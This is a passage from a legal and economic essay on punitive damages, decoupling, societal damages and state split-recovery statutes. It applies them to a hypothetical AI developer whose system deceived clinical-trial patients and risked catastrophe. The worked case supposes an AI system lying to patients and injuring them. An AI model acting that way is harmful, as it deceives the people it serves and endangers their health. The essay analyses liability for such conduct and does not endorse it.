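The value of p, assumed fixed so far, depends partly on how many injured people sue and how hard they fight, and both depend on what they expect to receive. In *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, Choi and Sanchirico (2004) ask why the right "bounty" for plaintiffs should be the same amount as the right "fine" for defendants.

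A large enough bounty can make people want to be injured. The ordinary multiplier mostly avoids this problem. A homeowner who doesn't know whether her fire will leave any evidence has a one-in-four chance of collecting $4 million, so on average she gets back the $1 million she lost and has no reason to hope for a fire. But someone who sets the fire herself can improve her chance of collecting by making sure the evidence survives.

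In the worked case, nothing offsets the windfall, and every injured person who wins collects 801 times her loss. If $1 million is enough to make her indifferent to the injury, she gains on average from being injured whenever her chance of winning exceeds one in 801, ignoring legal costs. People would have a strong financial reason to volunteer for badly supervised clinical trials. A user might coax a chatbot into giving dangerous advice and then follow it, and others would fake injuries.

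Faking an injury to collect damages is fraud, and a court can reduce or refuse damages to someone who knowingly took the risk. But the developer would have to prove what the plaintiff knew and intended, and the people most determined to collect would avoid leaving written evidence. If these defenses failed, the developer would pay for injuries it could do little to prevent, which is expensive and bad for deterrence.

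Large awards also attract lawsuits from people who were genuinely injured. Economists treat the award as a transfer from one person to another, but the lawyers' and experts' time as a real cost. In *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages* (2012), Polinsky and Shavell themselves concluded that damages equal to the harm are not the right amount once litigation costs are counted.

The extra lawsuits undermine the simple multiplier too. Suppose that all the heater fires are traceable, but suing is expensive, so a quarter of the homeowners would sue for $1 million, half for $2 million and three-quarters for $4 million. If a court sees a quarter of them suing and awards $4 million, three-quarters will sue, and the company will pay an average of $3 million for every $1 million fire. The correct award is $2 million, because half the homeowners will sue for it and the company will pay an average of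 $1 million per fire. Hylton and Miceli (2005) raise this problem against the 1/p rule for civil cases in *Should Tort Damages be Multiplied?*, where they argue that the multiplier has to account for the lawsuits it creates.

Finally, both sides spend more on a lawsuit when more is at stake. Choi and Sanchirico cite a study of American civil cases in which lawyers' median hours were more than two and a half times as high, and their mean hours almost four times as high, when over $500,000 was at stake. In the worked case, a developer that could lower its chance of losing by one percentage point would save about $8 million on average, so it would be worth spending $7 million on experts to do it.

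### Decoupling

Most of these problems come from the size of the plaintiff's award, which a court could shrink without reducing what the defendant pays. Making the two amounts different is called decoupling. If the plaintiff receives less than the defendant pays, the government keeps the difference, and if she receives more, the government pays the difference.

In the heater example, with the company's own legal costs left out, the possibilities look like this:

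| Rule | Company pays | Homeowner receives | Share who sue | Average cost to company per fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $1 million | $1 million | 1/4 | $250,000 |
| Simple multiplier | $4 million | $4 million | 3/4 | $3 million |
| Multiplier adjusted for extra suits | $2 million | $2 million | 1/2 | $1 million |
| Decoupled | $4 million | $1 million | 1/4 | $1 million |

The last two rules give the company the same incentive, but decoupling results in half as many lawsuits. It also removes the homeowner's windfall, although that was not the reason for adopting it here.

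Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, proved that this trick works in general, at least in a simple model. A company chooses how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. The victim then sues if the award, x, is greater than her cost of going to trial, which varies from one victim to another. Write F(x) for the share of victims who sue, y for what the company pays when it loses, and b for its own trial costs. After an accident, the company expects to lose:

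F(x) × (y + b)

If y rises and x falls so that this product stays the same, the company takes as much care as before. Just as many people get hurt, but fewer of them sue and the parties spend less on trials. This improvement is possible whenever y can go higher, so the best policy is to set y as high as possible. Polinsky and Che compare the result to the economist Gary Becker's argument for catching few criminals and fining them heavily. They accept that it faces a similar criticism, since governments hardly ever impose fines as high as a person's wealth. If companies dislike risk, for example, the best payment is lower than the maximum.

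Polinsky and Che found that whether plaintiffs should receive less than defendants pay depends on the size of the harm. For very small harms, lawsuits aren't worth their cost, and the award should be close to zero. For very large ones, the company is already paying the most it can, so the only way to make it more careful is to bring more lawsuits. The plaintiff's award should then keep rising past what the company pays, with the government supplying the rest. They suggest a rule of thumb that would give plaintiffs a fraction of the defendant's payment in low-loss cases and a multiple of it in high-loss ones.

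This result is awkward for anyone who hoped economics would eliminate the windfall, because an AI catastrophe is about as large as a harm can be. But the award rises without limit only because Polinsky and Che assume that, however large it is, some victims will still find it too expensive to sue. If no victim needed more than $40 million to bring her case, a larger award would produce no more lawsuits, so there would be no reason to offer it. They also note that paying plaintiffs more than defendants lose would tempt people to fabricate accidents to collect the government's contribution. If criminal penalties couldn't prevent this, the gap between the two amounts might have to be narrower.

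Choi and Sanchirico have a stronger argument for letting the plaintiff keep the money. Polinsky and Che consider how many people sue but treat the effort put into each case as fixed. Suppose instead that a plaintiff who stands to receive less hires fewer experts, and her chance of winning falls by one percentage point. On average, that saves the defendant 50 cents if $50 is at stake and $50,000 if $5 million is at stake. Raising the defendant's payment does little to restore the lost deterrence, because if he has an even chance of losing, each additional dollar adds only 50 cents to what he expects to pay. In a high-stakes case, the payment would have to rise by much more than the award fell. The defendant would then spend more on his defense, and the increase could easily exceed what the plaintiff's side had saved.

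They conclude that in high-stakes suits against rich defendants, the plaintiff should receive at least as much as the defendant pays. The argument is even stronger when her lawyer works for a share of the winnings. To prevent too many lawsuits, they would charge a filing fee, which discourages people from suing but doesn't reduce their effort once they have sued.

A lawsuit against a frontier AI developer would fit this description very well. But if the plaintiff in the worked case had an even chance of winning, her expected punitive damages would be $400 million, so the filing fee would have to be around $400 million to remove the windfall in advance. Few injured patients have that much, so she would have to find investors to pay it.

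The argument also depends on the plaintiff's effort continuing to rise with her award. In Choi and Sanchirico's model, a larger award always leads her to produce more evidence, and more evidence always improves her chances. That is plausible when her award rises from $1 million to $10 million, but less plausible when it rises from $700 million to $800 million, because it is hard to see what else her lawyers would spend money on.

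Settlement is another weakness of decoupling. If the developer would lose $801 million at trial and the plaintiff would keep only $50 million, both of them prefer a private settlement at any figure in between. Polinsky and Che find that deterrence survives when the plaintiff can make a final, take-it-or-leave-it demand, because she will ask for nearly everything the developer could lose. When the defendant makes the final offer, he pays close to the least she would accept, and much of the deterrence disappears. (How people settle in practice is an empirical matter.)

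### What a deterrence theorist should say about the $800 million

The developer should pay damages for the risk it imposed on everyone if the estimate of that risk is sound and the plaintiff's injury is a reasonable occasion for collecting them. Deterrence alone doesn't entitle the plaintiff to the money. She should get enough of it to produce a well-argued lawsuit, and preferably no more, since a larger award gives people an incentive to get hurt.

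Suppose a good case against the developer would cost $20 million and have an even chance of success. Whoever finances it would need to collect more than $40 million if it wins. The $1 million in compensatory damages wouldn't be nearly enough to get the case started, but an award of $50 million might be. Most of that award should go toward the cost and risk of the case, leaving the plaintiff only a little better off than if the system had never injured her. Patients who sued later could reuse much of the evidence and would need a smaller incentive.

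The $50 million is only a guess, and the plaintiff's side might need several times as much to keep up if the developer spent $200 million on its defense. But to justify giving her the full $801 million, the last few hundred million would have to noticeably affect the lawsuit, and it probably wouldn't.

A $50 million award leaves $751 million over. For deterrence, that money can go to anyone who won't give it back to the developer.

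## The view that the excess is owed to society

If the plaintiff in the worked case kept $50 million, someone would have to decide what to do with the other $751 million. Sharkey (2003) would look for the other people the developer had hurt. She argues that large punitive awards often include compensation for people who never came to court. She calls this money societal damages, and thinks the law should separate it from the punishment and pay it to those people.

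An economist could accept this, since the defendant still pays for all the harm it did. It also partly answers the corrective-justice objection, because each recipient gets money for her own loss.

### Compensation inside punitive awards

Gore, a doctor in Alabama, bought a new BMW and later learned that the company had repainted it before the sale. In *BMW v. Gore*, a jury found that the repainting had lowered the car's resale value by $4,000 and awarded him $4 million in punitive damages. BMW had sold 983 repainted cars nationwide, and Gore had argued that $4 million was a fair penalty for overcharging about a thousand customers by $4,000 each. The Alabama Supreme Court halved the award, the US Supreme Court struck it down, and the Alabama court then replaced it with $50,000. The Alabama court didn't explain the figure, but Sharkey points out that BMW had sold fourteen of the cars in Alabama,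 and fourteen losses of $4,000 come to $56,000.

Utah's courts reasoned in a similar way about State Farm, an insurer that had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against its customers, the Campbells. The jury awarded them $145 million in punitive damages after hearing that the company had been shortchanging policyholders around the country for two decades. The trial court called the harm "minor to the individual but massive in the aggregate". (The US Supreme Court struck this award down too.)

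These cases show that juries and judges count other people's losses, but not that they mean to compensate anyone. A jury that wanted to punish BMW for every repainted car would do the same multiplication. Sharkey also mentions a study in which a quarter of respondents said they intended a punitive award as extra compensation, but they meant it for the plaintiff. None of Gore's $4 million would have gone to the other 982 buyers. Her argument is stronger as a proposal for changing the law, because if a court reaches $4 million by adding up a thousand people's losses, those people have a better claim to most of it than Gore does.

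### Specific and diffuse harms

Sharkey distinguishes specific harms, which fall on people a court could identify, from diffuse harms, which fall on a large group or on society as a whole.

Sharkey uses the term "absent plaintiffs" for people who suffer specific harms and could have sued but didn't. Debra Ciraolo, arrested in New York for a minor offense, sued the city after jail staff strip-searched her without reason to suspect she was hiding something. The jury awarded her $19,645 in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages. The city had a policy of searching everyone this way, and its records showed that it had searched about 65,000 people. If each of them suffered as much as Ciraolo, the total harm was almost $1.3 billion. Ciraolo would receive all of that under the ordinary multiplier, but under Sharkey's proposal she would keep her $19,645 and the rest would go to the others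 who were searched.

An appeals court threw out Ciraolo's punitive award because cities are immune from punitive damages, but New York soon faced a class action and agreed to pay $50 million for 50,000 searches. That is about $1,000 a search, a twentieth of what the jury had given Ciraolo in compensatory damages. Multiplying one person's damages by the number of victims can therefore produce a badly wrong total if that person's case isn't typical.

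Sharkey uses the term "quasi-plaintiffs" for people who suffer an injury similar to the plaintiff's, but not badly enough to have a legal claim. Mary Howard, an assistant manager at a Nebraska truck stop, won $1,000 in compensation and $2,000 in punitive damages because a coworker had sexually harassed her. The jury heard that he had also directed lewd gestures and offensive jokes at four other women. It isn't clear that any of the four could have won her own case, but Sharkey suggests that the jury could have assessed the harm to each of them and made the employer pay for it.

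This step is controversial because the law deliberately leaves many injuries without a remedy. Sharkey replies that injunctions already help people who couldn't sue. If one worker gets a court to stop an unlawful practice, everyone else at the company benefits. But to divide money among four women, a court has to work out how much the practice hurt each of them, which it doesn't need to do to stop the practice. Sharkey acknowledges that some of the women may not have felt injured at all.

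For specific harms, Sharkey proposes a fund that pays the people the defendant injured, in amounts the jury sets. Diffuse harms need a different kind of fund because nobody can list the victims. The damage may be too general, as with the effect of smoking on public health, or the defendant may have hidden what it did. Sharkey would leave these cases to legislatures, which might, for example, set damages for bad-faith insurers at five times the plaintiff's loss and put the extra money into a program that helps people with insurance. She is warier of judges choosing a cause, and thinks the Ohio Supreme Court may have exceeded its authority when it sent part of an award to cancer research.

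### A class action after the verdict

In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. Before the trial, a judge has to certify the class, which means deciding that the claims have enough in common for one case to resolve them. Judges often refuse in physical injury cases because the victims' circumstances differ too much. Sharkey proposes forming the class after the first plaintiff has won.

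Suppose the plaintiff in the worked case sues alone. The jury finds the developer liable and awards her $1 million. The same jury then considers whether the developer was reckless. If the jury finds recklessness, the plaintiff's lawyers present evidence about the other patients, and the judge applies the usual class-action rules to decide which of them belong in the class. The jury puts their losses at $99 million, and the developer pays that sum into a fund.

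Each patient can then take her share or bring her own lawsuit. If the jury has set aside $2 million for a patient who chooses to sue, the court can keep that money in escrow and count it toward whatever she wins. She can also ask for punitive damages in that lawsuit for her own mistreatment.

The original plaintiff has little reason to spend months proving other people's injuries, so Sharkey proposes paying the plaintiff's lawyers a share of what the others recover. A one-third fee would bring them $33 million. Sharkey also suggests that a plaintiff might receive something extra for the burden of coming forward, though this would still be far less than $800 million.

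Defendants would have good reason to complain that the other patients could still sue if the first plaintiff lost and could join the winning side if she won. Congress and the courts revised the class-action rules in 1966 partly to stop people from waiting to see who won. Sharkey answers that defendants already face this problem, since a later plaintiff can sometimes rely on an earlier plaintiff's victory. But judges can refuse to allow this when the later plaintiff could easily have joined the first case, so it only partly answers the complaint.

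The absent patients would also be at risk, because a developer could overpay a friendly plaintiff for her own injury in return for help in losing the second phase, and the result might bind everyone else. Sharkey considers such sham litigation a serious danger. Her scheme would work best in cases like Ciraolo's, where the defendant has treated everyone much the same way and kept records. It would be harder to use where a jury had seen one sick patient and had to estimate what the same drug had done to thousands of others.

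### What societal damages would cover in the worked case

Applied to the worked case, the theory would produce something like this:

| People harmed | Example | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff | The patient who sued | $1 million |
| Absent plaintiffs | The other patients who fell ill | $99 million, divided according to their injuries |
| Quasi-plaintiffs | Patients whom the system deceived but who stayed healthy | Whatever the jury thinks the deception was worth |
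| Society in general | Regulators who had to investigate, and people who now avoid clinical trials | Money for a fund that makes trials safer |

The last two amounts would be hard to estimate, but they would have to be enormous to bring the total near $80 billion. Nearly all of the $80 billion is for an extinction that didn't happen, so societal damages don't cover it.

Sharkey recognized this limit in a footnote. She put "unrealized" torts, such as exposing the public to a risk of great harm, in a separate category she called anti-social penalties. She thought these were closer to criminal fines and raised different questions about what courts and legislatures should do. Her second phase would also require recklessness, while Weil wants developers to pay even when they have been careful.

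One could argue that her theory still covers the $80 billion because the risk itself is a harm. Everyone alive would then be a quasi-plaintiff with a claim worth $10. Delivering $10 to each of them would cost too much, so a fund could spend the money for their benefit, as it would for victims whom nobody could identify. But the four women at the truck stop had at least put up with the man's behavior. Most of the 8 billion people would never have heard of the developer, and their lives would have gone on as before.

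### What a fund for unrealized risk should pay for

The AI safety fund that Weil discussed in 2024 would receive part of the punitive damages, but only if a legislature created it. If courts started scaling awards to a possible catastrophe without waiting for legislation, plaintiffs would presumably keep the full amount until the fund existed.

One option for a legislature that created the fund would be to save the money for the victims of a later catastrophe, but the fund would be far too small. A home insurer can pay a $1 million claim out of $1,000 premiums because it has collected from a thousand customers and only one of them has had a fire. In the worked case, the $80 billion is one millionth of the possible loss, so the fund would need a million payments of that size to cover an extinction, which would leave no one to compensate. A government guarantee wouldn't help, because *Insuring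 Uninsurable Risks from AI* points out that governments couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either. Even if AI killed only a million people, $80 billion would cover just 8,000 of the deaths at $10 million each.

A reserve would be more useful after a smaller disaster. If an accident did $100 billion of damage and bankrupted a developer worth $20 billion, the reserve could pay the rest. Missouri already has a fund for tort victims whose injurers can't pay. But the legislature would have to decide what to do with the money if no disaster came. Returning it to the developer would undo most of the deterrence, because the developer would have lost only the use of its money for a while.

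There is a better case for spending the excess on monitoring, because a near-miss can leave a danger in place. Other hospitals may be running the same system, and someone has to find out whether it is deceiving their patients too. The developer has caused that expense, so making it pay is close to ordinary compensation. In a Kansas case that Sharkey describes, landowners sued the operator of a salt plant that had polluted their property. The judge awarded $10 million in punitive damages but put the award on hold to give the company a chance to clean up the salt, which would otherwise have kept spreading downstream to other people's land. Three years later the company had no workable plan, and the judge enforced the award. A court could similarly order an AI developer to fix its system. The developer should still have to pay most of the money, though, because otherwise it could release dangerous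 systems and repair only those found to be dangerous.

The money could also go to the government body that inspects AI systems. An Alabama judge proposed something like this in an insurance-fraud case, arguing that the public's share of the award should go to the state's insurance department rather than its general budget. But an agency that depends on awards has a reason to want large ones, so whoever estimates the probability of catastrophe for the court shouldn't work for the agency that receives the money.

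Safety research would reduce the risk the developer is paying for. It could also benefit people everywhere, whereas putting the money into a state's general budget would do very little for non-Americans, who make up about 96% of the people the developer endangered.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes choosing the research through quadratic financing, in which the government would use the fees from its insurance scheme to top up developers' own contributions to safety projects. A project's total budget is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million and no top-up. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. This favors research that many developers find useful, which each would otherwise tend to leave to the others to fund.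 The government would need to watch for companies that split one contribution among several names.

The same plan could distribute punitive damages, but it would return some of the money to the industry that paid it. That needn't weaken deterrence, as long as the amount a developer receives doesn't depend on the amount it paid. A developer that loses $751 million in court and can apply for the same grants as its competitors is still $751 million worse off than if it had won. But if it could direct its payment to research it had already planned, the award would cost it much less.

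The legislature might not stick to the purpose it chose. In 1998, 46 American states settled with four tobacco companies, and much of the money went to things like highways, sidewalks and juvenile detention centers. Sharkey cites reports from 2001 that found only 5–7% went to tobacco programs, such as helping people quit. Even a strict rule about spending can fail, because a legislature can put $751 million of damages into AI safety while cutting what it already spends there.

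The amount a developer owes also need not match the amount researchers can use. If new evidence made extinction look ten times as likely, the developer would owe ten times as much, but nobody would know how to spend $800 billion on safety research. A sensible fund would pay for monitoring first, then for as much research as looked worthwhile, and keep a limited reserve. The rest could reduce everyone's taxes.

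### Paying for a loss nobody suffered

A fund would stop the plaintiff from collecting other people's money, but the developer could still object that there is no one else to compensate. It has hurt some patients and paid them $100 million. However well the fund spent the remaining $80 billion, it wouldn't be repairing any harm the developer had done.

The best reply is to admit that the $80 billion is a charge for taking a risk with other people's lives, not compensation. A homeowner who buys fire insurance for thirty years and never has a fire hasn't wasted her money, because she was paying for the risk. The comparison is imperfect because she could have collected after a fire. Nobody could collect after an extinction, which is the reason for charging the developer beforehand.

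The charge also has some connection to what went wrong, because Weil would limit it to cases where protecting the patients would also have reduced the larger risk. The developer would pay for failing to deal with its system's tendency to deceive people, which had already hurt patients and might have caused far worse harm.

This reply makes it harder to explain why the developer should pay only after a near-miss. If the $80 billion is a charge for risk, a competitor that deployed an equally dangerous system ought to pay the same, even if it injured nobody. Under Weil's formula it would pay nothing. The government scheme in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would charge both companies, because every developer above a certain size would owe a fee for each training run. A lawsuit does have the advantage that the plaintiff's lawyers can demand the developer's internal records and question its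 engineers under oath, so a court may learn things about the risk that nobody would have told a government survey.

A country could use both, but it would have to avoid charging twice for the same risk. Sharkey discusses this problem in the case of the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages on top of about $500 million in compensation. Exxon could also have faced more than $5 billion in criminal fines, but it settled with the state and federal governments for a $25 million criminal fine and $100 million in restitution. If an AI developer had already paid the government a fee for the risk of extinction, a court should subtract that fee from the $80 billion.

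## Laws that split awards between plaintiffs and public funds

Split-recovery statutes send part of some punitive awards to the public. American legislatures were passing them decades before anyone proposed doing the same for AI. Thirteen states have had one, and eight still do. The complaint behind them dates back to at least 1877, when a chief justice of Wisconsin, quoted by Sharkey, wondered why extra damages should go to a plaintiff who had already received full compensation, "and not to the public on whose behalf he [the wrongdoer] is punished."

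Most of the current statutes date from 1986 and 1987, when businesses were complaining about the cost of liability insurance. Legislators wanted to discourage punitive damages claims, stop windfalls and, in some states, raise money. Sharkey cites the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, who concluded that Indiana's legislators seemed mainly to want less deterrence and Missouri's to want revenue. Weil wants developers to face more deterrence, so his proposal would use a tool that some legislatures adopted for nearly the opposite purpose.

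### From verdict to payment

Georgia's statute covers only product-liability cases. The jury first decides whether the defendant should pay punitive damages, then hears evidence about how much. Once the court issues a judgment, the state becomes a judgment creditor for its share and can collect it like any other court-ordered debt. The plaintiff gets her compensatory damages first, and then she and the state have equal claims on whatever the defendant can pay. The defendant can give the state's share to the court clerk, who has 60 days to pass it on to the State Treasurer.

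Under the Indiana Code's *Payment and allocation of damages* (2026), the defendant must tell the attorney general about the verdict and pay the whole punitive award to the court clerk, who divides it. The attorney general can agree to accept less than the state's full share.

How a law treats the lawyer's fee can matter as much as the state's percentage. Suppose a jury awards $900,000 in punitive damages, the state's share is 75% and the plaintiff's lawyer charges a third. In Georgia, the state and the plaintiff each bear part of the fee, so the lawyer gets $300,000, the state gets $450,000 and the plaintiff keeps $150,000. In Indiana, the state takes its full $675,000, and the plaintiff pays her lawyer out of the remaining $225,000. If he charges a third of that, she still keeps $150,000, but he earns $75,000 instead of $300,000.

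Suppose a plaintiff wins $900,000 and receives less than $300,000 after the state takes its portion. If her lawyer is entitled to a third of the whole award, she owes him more than she received. Sharkey noted that Indiana's statute didn't settle whether a lawyer could charge for the state's portion. Oregon limits the lawyer's fee to 20% of the punitive award.

### The statutes in force

| State | Public share | How the plaintiff's lawyer is paid | Recipient |
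|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 50% | Fee based on the whole award | General fund |
| Georgia | 75%, in product-liability cases only | State and plaintiff each bear part | State treasury |
| Illinois | Up to the judge | Up to the judge | Department of Human Services |
| Indiana | 75% | From the plaintiff's share | Fund for victims of violent crime |
| Iowa | At least 75%, less costs and fees, unless the conduct was directed at the plaintiff | Before the split | Fund for legal aid and insurance assistance |
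| Missouri | 50% | Before the split | Fund for tort victims who can't collect, with part going to legal aid |
| Oregon | 70% | From the plaintiff's share | Crime victims' compensation and court facilities |
| Utah | 50% above a threshold ($20,000 in 2003) | Before the split | General fund |

The entries for Georgia, Indiana, Iowa and Oregon follow recent versions of their codes. The other four follow Sharkey's 2003 survey, and Law360's *Ford's $1.7B Trial Loss Puts Spotlight On Hush Deals, Ga. Law* (2022) listed all eight laws as still in force. Oregon plaintiffs kept half of punitive damages until 1997 and 40% when Sharkey wrote. They now receive 30% under the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Distribution of punitive damages*.

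Five other states once had split-award laws but no longer do. Kansas let its law, which covered only medical malpractice, expire in 1989, and New York let its law expire in 1994. Florida cut the state's share from 60% to 35% in 1992 and later repealed the law. California had a temporary statute from 2004 to 2006. The Colorado Supreme Court struck down that state's law.

These laws have raised little money in some states. In its law's first sixteen years, Illinois received two payments, of $2,000 and $23,000. Then, in 2003, a judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $3 billion in punitive damages, all of it to the state, for misleading smokers of light cigarettes, but the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the judgment two years later. Jim Butler, a Georgia plaintiffs' lawyer, told Law360 that his state had collected only once in 35 years. In that case, a jury awarded $2 million in punitive damages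 over a surgical mesh, and Georgia got about $782,000 after fees and costs, or 39% of the award instead of 75%.

### Iowa's test

Iowa's statute is the only one of the eight that makes the split depend on whom the defendant was acting against. Under the Iowa Code's *Punitive or Exemplary Damages*, the jury can award punitive damages only if it finds that the defendant showed willful and wanton disregard for someone's rights or safety. It also decides whether the conduct was "directed specifically at the claimant". If it was, the claimant keeps the full award. Otherwise, the court deducts costs and fees, may give the claimant up to 25% of the award, and sends the rest to a civil reparations trust fund.

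This comes close to the narrower corrective-justice position, which lets a plaintiff collect punitive damages only for her own mistreatment. If a man spreads malicious lies about his neighbor, the neighbor keeps the punitive damages, but if a company sells a dangerous heater to thousands of strangers and one of them gets burned, most of the punitive damages go to the fund.

Indiana makes no such distinction. Claims Journal's *Court Upholds Indiana’s Limit on Civil Damages* (2013) reported on a plaintiff who was sexually abused by a priest as a child and won $150,000 in punitive damages. The Indiana Supreme Court held that the state's limit on punitive damages applied and that three-quarters of the reduced award would go to the state fund. The abuse was aimed directly at the plaintiff, so in Iowa the plaintiff would presumably have kept the whole award.

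The AI case is more like the heater case, because the developer had never heard of this patient. A jury applying Iowa's test would probably find that the developer's conduct was not directed at her, so most of the money left after legal fees would go to the fund.

Her lawyer could reasonably reply that the system lied to her personally. The jury has to consider the conduct of the developer, which is the defendant, and not that of the system. But if a human recruiter had told her the same lies, his employer might have been liable for them, and she could argue that the developer should be liable for its software in the same way. If the jury agreed, she would keep all $800 million, although the danger to everyone else would be no more of a wrong to her than before.

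Iowa's law has this weakness because it classifies whole cases rather than parts of an award. An AI statute could instead require the jury to set two figures: one for how the developer treated the plaintiff, which she would keep, and one for the catastrophe it risked, which would go to a fund. If the jury decided that her mistreatment deserved $14 million, the upper end of the rough scale from the English cases, she would receive that amount however likely extinction turned out to be.

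Iowa has also added exceptions that don't depend on whom the defendant endangered. Since 2023, plaintiffs have kept the full award in claims against doctors and hospitals over patient care, and in cases involving the operation of commercial vehicles. The patient in the worked case might therefore keep everything if, instead of the developer, she sued the hospital that ran the trial, and someone hit by a self-driving truck might also keep the full award.

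### The worked case in Iowa and Indiana

Suppose an Iowa court awards the plaintiff $800 million in punitive damages, finds that the defendant's conduct wasn't directed at her, and gives her the maximum share. Suppose also that her lawyers charge a one-third contingency fee.

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Plaintiff | $200 million |
| Lawyers | $267 million |
| Civil reparations trust fund | $333 million |

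She still collects $200 million in punitive damages, 200 times her loss, so most people who object to $800 million would object to this too. It looks even worse than the $50 million award considered under the deterrence view, because that award had to pay for the lawsuit, while here the lawyers have already been paid and she keeps the $200 million.

But the 25% is a maximum, so the statute's wording would let a judge award her 1%, or $8 million, and send the rest to the fund. That flexibility would be valuable in an AI case, since the cost and trouble of suing don't rise in proportion to the award. A quarter of a $100,000 award is $25,000, which may be too little to persuade anyone to sue, while a quarter of $800 million is far more than any plaintiff needs. A legislature that didn't want to leave this to judges could use a sliding scale. If plaintiffs kept 25% of the first $10 million and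 1% of anything above it, this plaintiff would receive $10.4 million.

The fund's purposes would also need changing. The Iowa money can go only to legal help for people who can't afford it and to insurance assistance, and neither would do anything about the system that caused the near-miss.

Indiana's statute would remove most of the windfall, mainly by capping punitive damages. The cap is three times compensatory damages or $50,000, whichever is greater, so the developer would owe this plaintiff at most $3 million in punitive damages. She would receive $750,000 of that, before paying her lawyer, and the crime victims' fund would receive the other $2.25 million. If everyone injured by the system sued and won the maximum, the developer would pay $300 million in punitive damages, compared with $80 billion under Weil's formula.

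Alaska has a similar limit but raises it when the defendant knowingly caused the injury for financial gain. The maximum is then the greatest of four times the compensatory damages, four times the gain, or $7 million. A developer that had knowingly saved $50 million by exposing patients to injury could owe $200 million, half of which would go to the state.

### Georgia's rule and the Ford verdict

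The largest recent test of Georgia's 75% rule was a lawsuit against Ford. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How Ford got hit with the largest verdicts in Georgia* (2025) describes the deaths of Debra and Herman Mills after their Ford F-250 rolled over in 2022. Their sons blamed a weak roof. Butler, who represented the sons, suggested an award of $10 billion and told the jurors, "This is your opportunity to do justice on behalf of everybody." In February 2025, the federal jury awarded the sons $30.5 million in compensation and $2.5 billion in punitive damages.

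The rule applied because this was a product-liability case. The state's three-quarters share of the punitive award would have been about $1.9 billion, minus its part of the legal costs. Ford (2025) asked the judge to reduce the award, arguing that the constitutional limits on fines applied because the state would receive a share.

Ford had sold about 5.2 million trucks with that roof, only 156,000 of them (3%) in Georgia. If the jury was punishing the company for all of them, as Ford complained, Georgia's treasury would have received the public's share of an award that mostly punished sales in other states. The mismatch would be even greater in the worked case, because Georgia's roughly 11 million people are only about one in 700 of those the developer put at risk.

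Because Ford settled, no one was required to pay the jury's award in full. Ford had first asked for a new trial or a reduction to $4.675 million. Butler Prather's *Auto Products / Wrongful Death*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm, dates the settlement to August 15, 2025. The terms aren't in the court documents, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Ford settles billion dollar Georgia lawsuits over fatal wrecks* (2025), so it isn't publicly known whether the state received anything.

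Georgia does not limit punitive damages in product-liability cases, but in most other cases it caps them at $250,000 and takes no share. The plaintiff's award could therefore depend on whether a court treated the AI system as a product or a service. If it was a product, the jury could award $800 million, and she would keep about $133 million after the state's share and a one-third fee for her lawyers. If it was a service, she would be awarded at most $250,000, unless the developer had specifically intended to cause harm.

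Georgia also allows only one punitive award against a defendant for the same act in a product-liability case, however many people it injured. Weil's formula spreads the $80 billion across all the injured people, so the first award would be $800 million and the developer would avoid the other $79.2 billion. To make the developer pay it all, the court would have to include the full $80 billion in the first award, and the plaintiff's quarter would be $20 billion before legal fees.

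### Whose property is a punitive award?

Plaintiffs who lost part of their awards to these statutes complained that the state had taken their property. The US Constitution and state constitutions require governments to pay for private property they take for public use. Paying a plaintiff for the state's share would defeat the statutes' purpose, so courts could uphold them only if that share had never been her property.

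Colorado's law failed this test. It gave the state a third of the punitive damages that a plaintiff collected, but under it the state had no interest in the money before payment was due. In *Kirk v. Denver Publishing* (1991), the Colorado Supreme Court reasoned that the judgment became the plaintiff's property once it was entered, so the state was taking a third of something she already owned. When Sharkey surveyed the cases in 2003, no other state's high court had struck down a split-recovery statute on this ground.

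Missouri's law instead treated half of any punitive judgment, after fees and expenses, as a judgment for the state from the beginning. Carl and Rita Fust had won $330,000 in punitive damages for malicious prosecution, after someone brought a baseless legal case against them. In *Fust v. Attorney General for the State of Missouri*, Chief Justice Holstein (1997) explained that the Fusts had never owned the state's half. He also rejected what he took to be the assumption behind *Kirk*, that a plaintiff could have a larger interest in the judgment than the law had recognized when her claim arose.

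Other courts ruled in much the same way. In *DeMendoza v. Huffman* (2002), Oregon's supreme court found no taking because plaintiffs have no inherent right to punitive damages, which it regarded as serving society's interests. Indiana's high court upheld the 75% share in *Cheatham v. Pohle* (2003), and Utah's upheld its own statute in *Smith v. Price Development* (2005).

The Alaska plaintiffs had not yet won any damages when they challenged a package of changes to tort law, including the state's half share. In *Evans v. State of Alaska*, Chief Justice Fabe (2002) upheld the package. She treated the plaintiffs' interest in unlimited damages as merely economic, so the state needed only a legitimate reason for the package's limits on damages. She left open whether the law could be invalid when applied to an actual award. Dan Reust, a later plaintiff, made that argument about his own award and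 lost.

The majority view seems right for future injuries. If a legislature can abolish punitive damages, it can also allow them on the condition that the plaintiff gets only part. The argument is much weaker if the legislature acts after the injury, and weaker still after the judgment. A state that wanted $751 million of the $800 million to go to a safety fund would need a statute in place before the near-miss, and couldn't safely wait until a court had awarded the money.

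A statute limited to AI might also be challenged for treating some injured people worse than others. In *McBride v. General Motors Corp* (1990), a federal court in Georgia rejected the 75% rule partly because it singled out product-liability plaintiffs, but Georgia's supreme court upheld the rule three years later in *Mack Trucks v. Conkle*. A legislature would have a fairly good reason for treating catastrophe-scaled awards differently, since almost none of the money would be for the plaintiff's own injury.

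None of these decisions settles the windfall objection, because whether a plaintiff owns an award is a separate question from whether she deserves it. A lottery winner, for example, owns a prize he did nothing to earn. *Kirk* could therefore be right about property even if every punitive award is a windfall. The Fusts may likewise have deserved their whole award even if *Fust* was rightly decided.

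The Fusts argued that they deserved it. Missouri's constitution protects people's enjoyment of "the gains of their own industry", and the couple claimed that filing a lawsuit, giving depositions and testifying at trial were a form of industry. Holstein replied that even if they were, the statute reimbursed the couple by deducting fees and expenses before the split. That deduction covers the Fusts' legal bills but doesn't compensate them for their time or the risk of losing.

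### Ohio's court-made split

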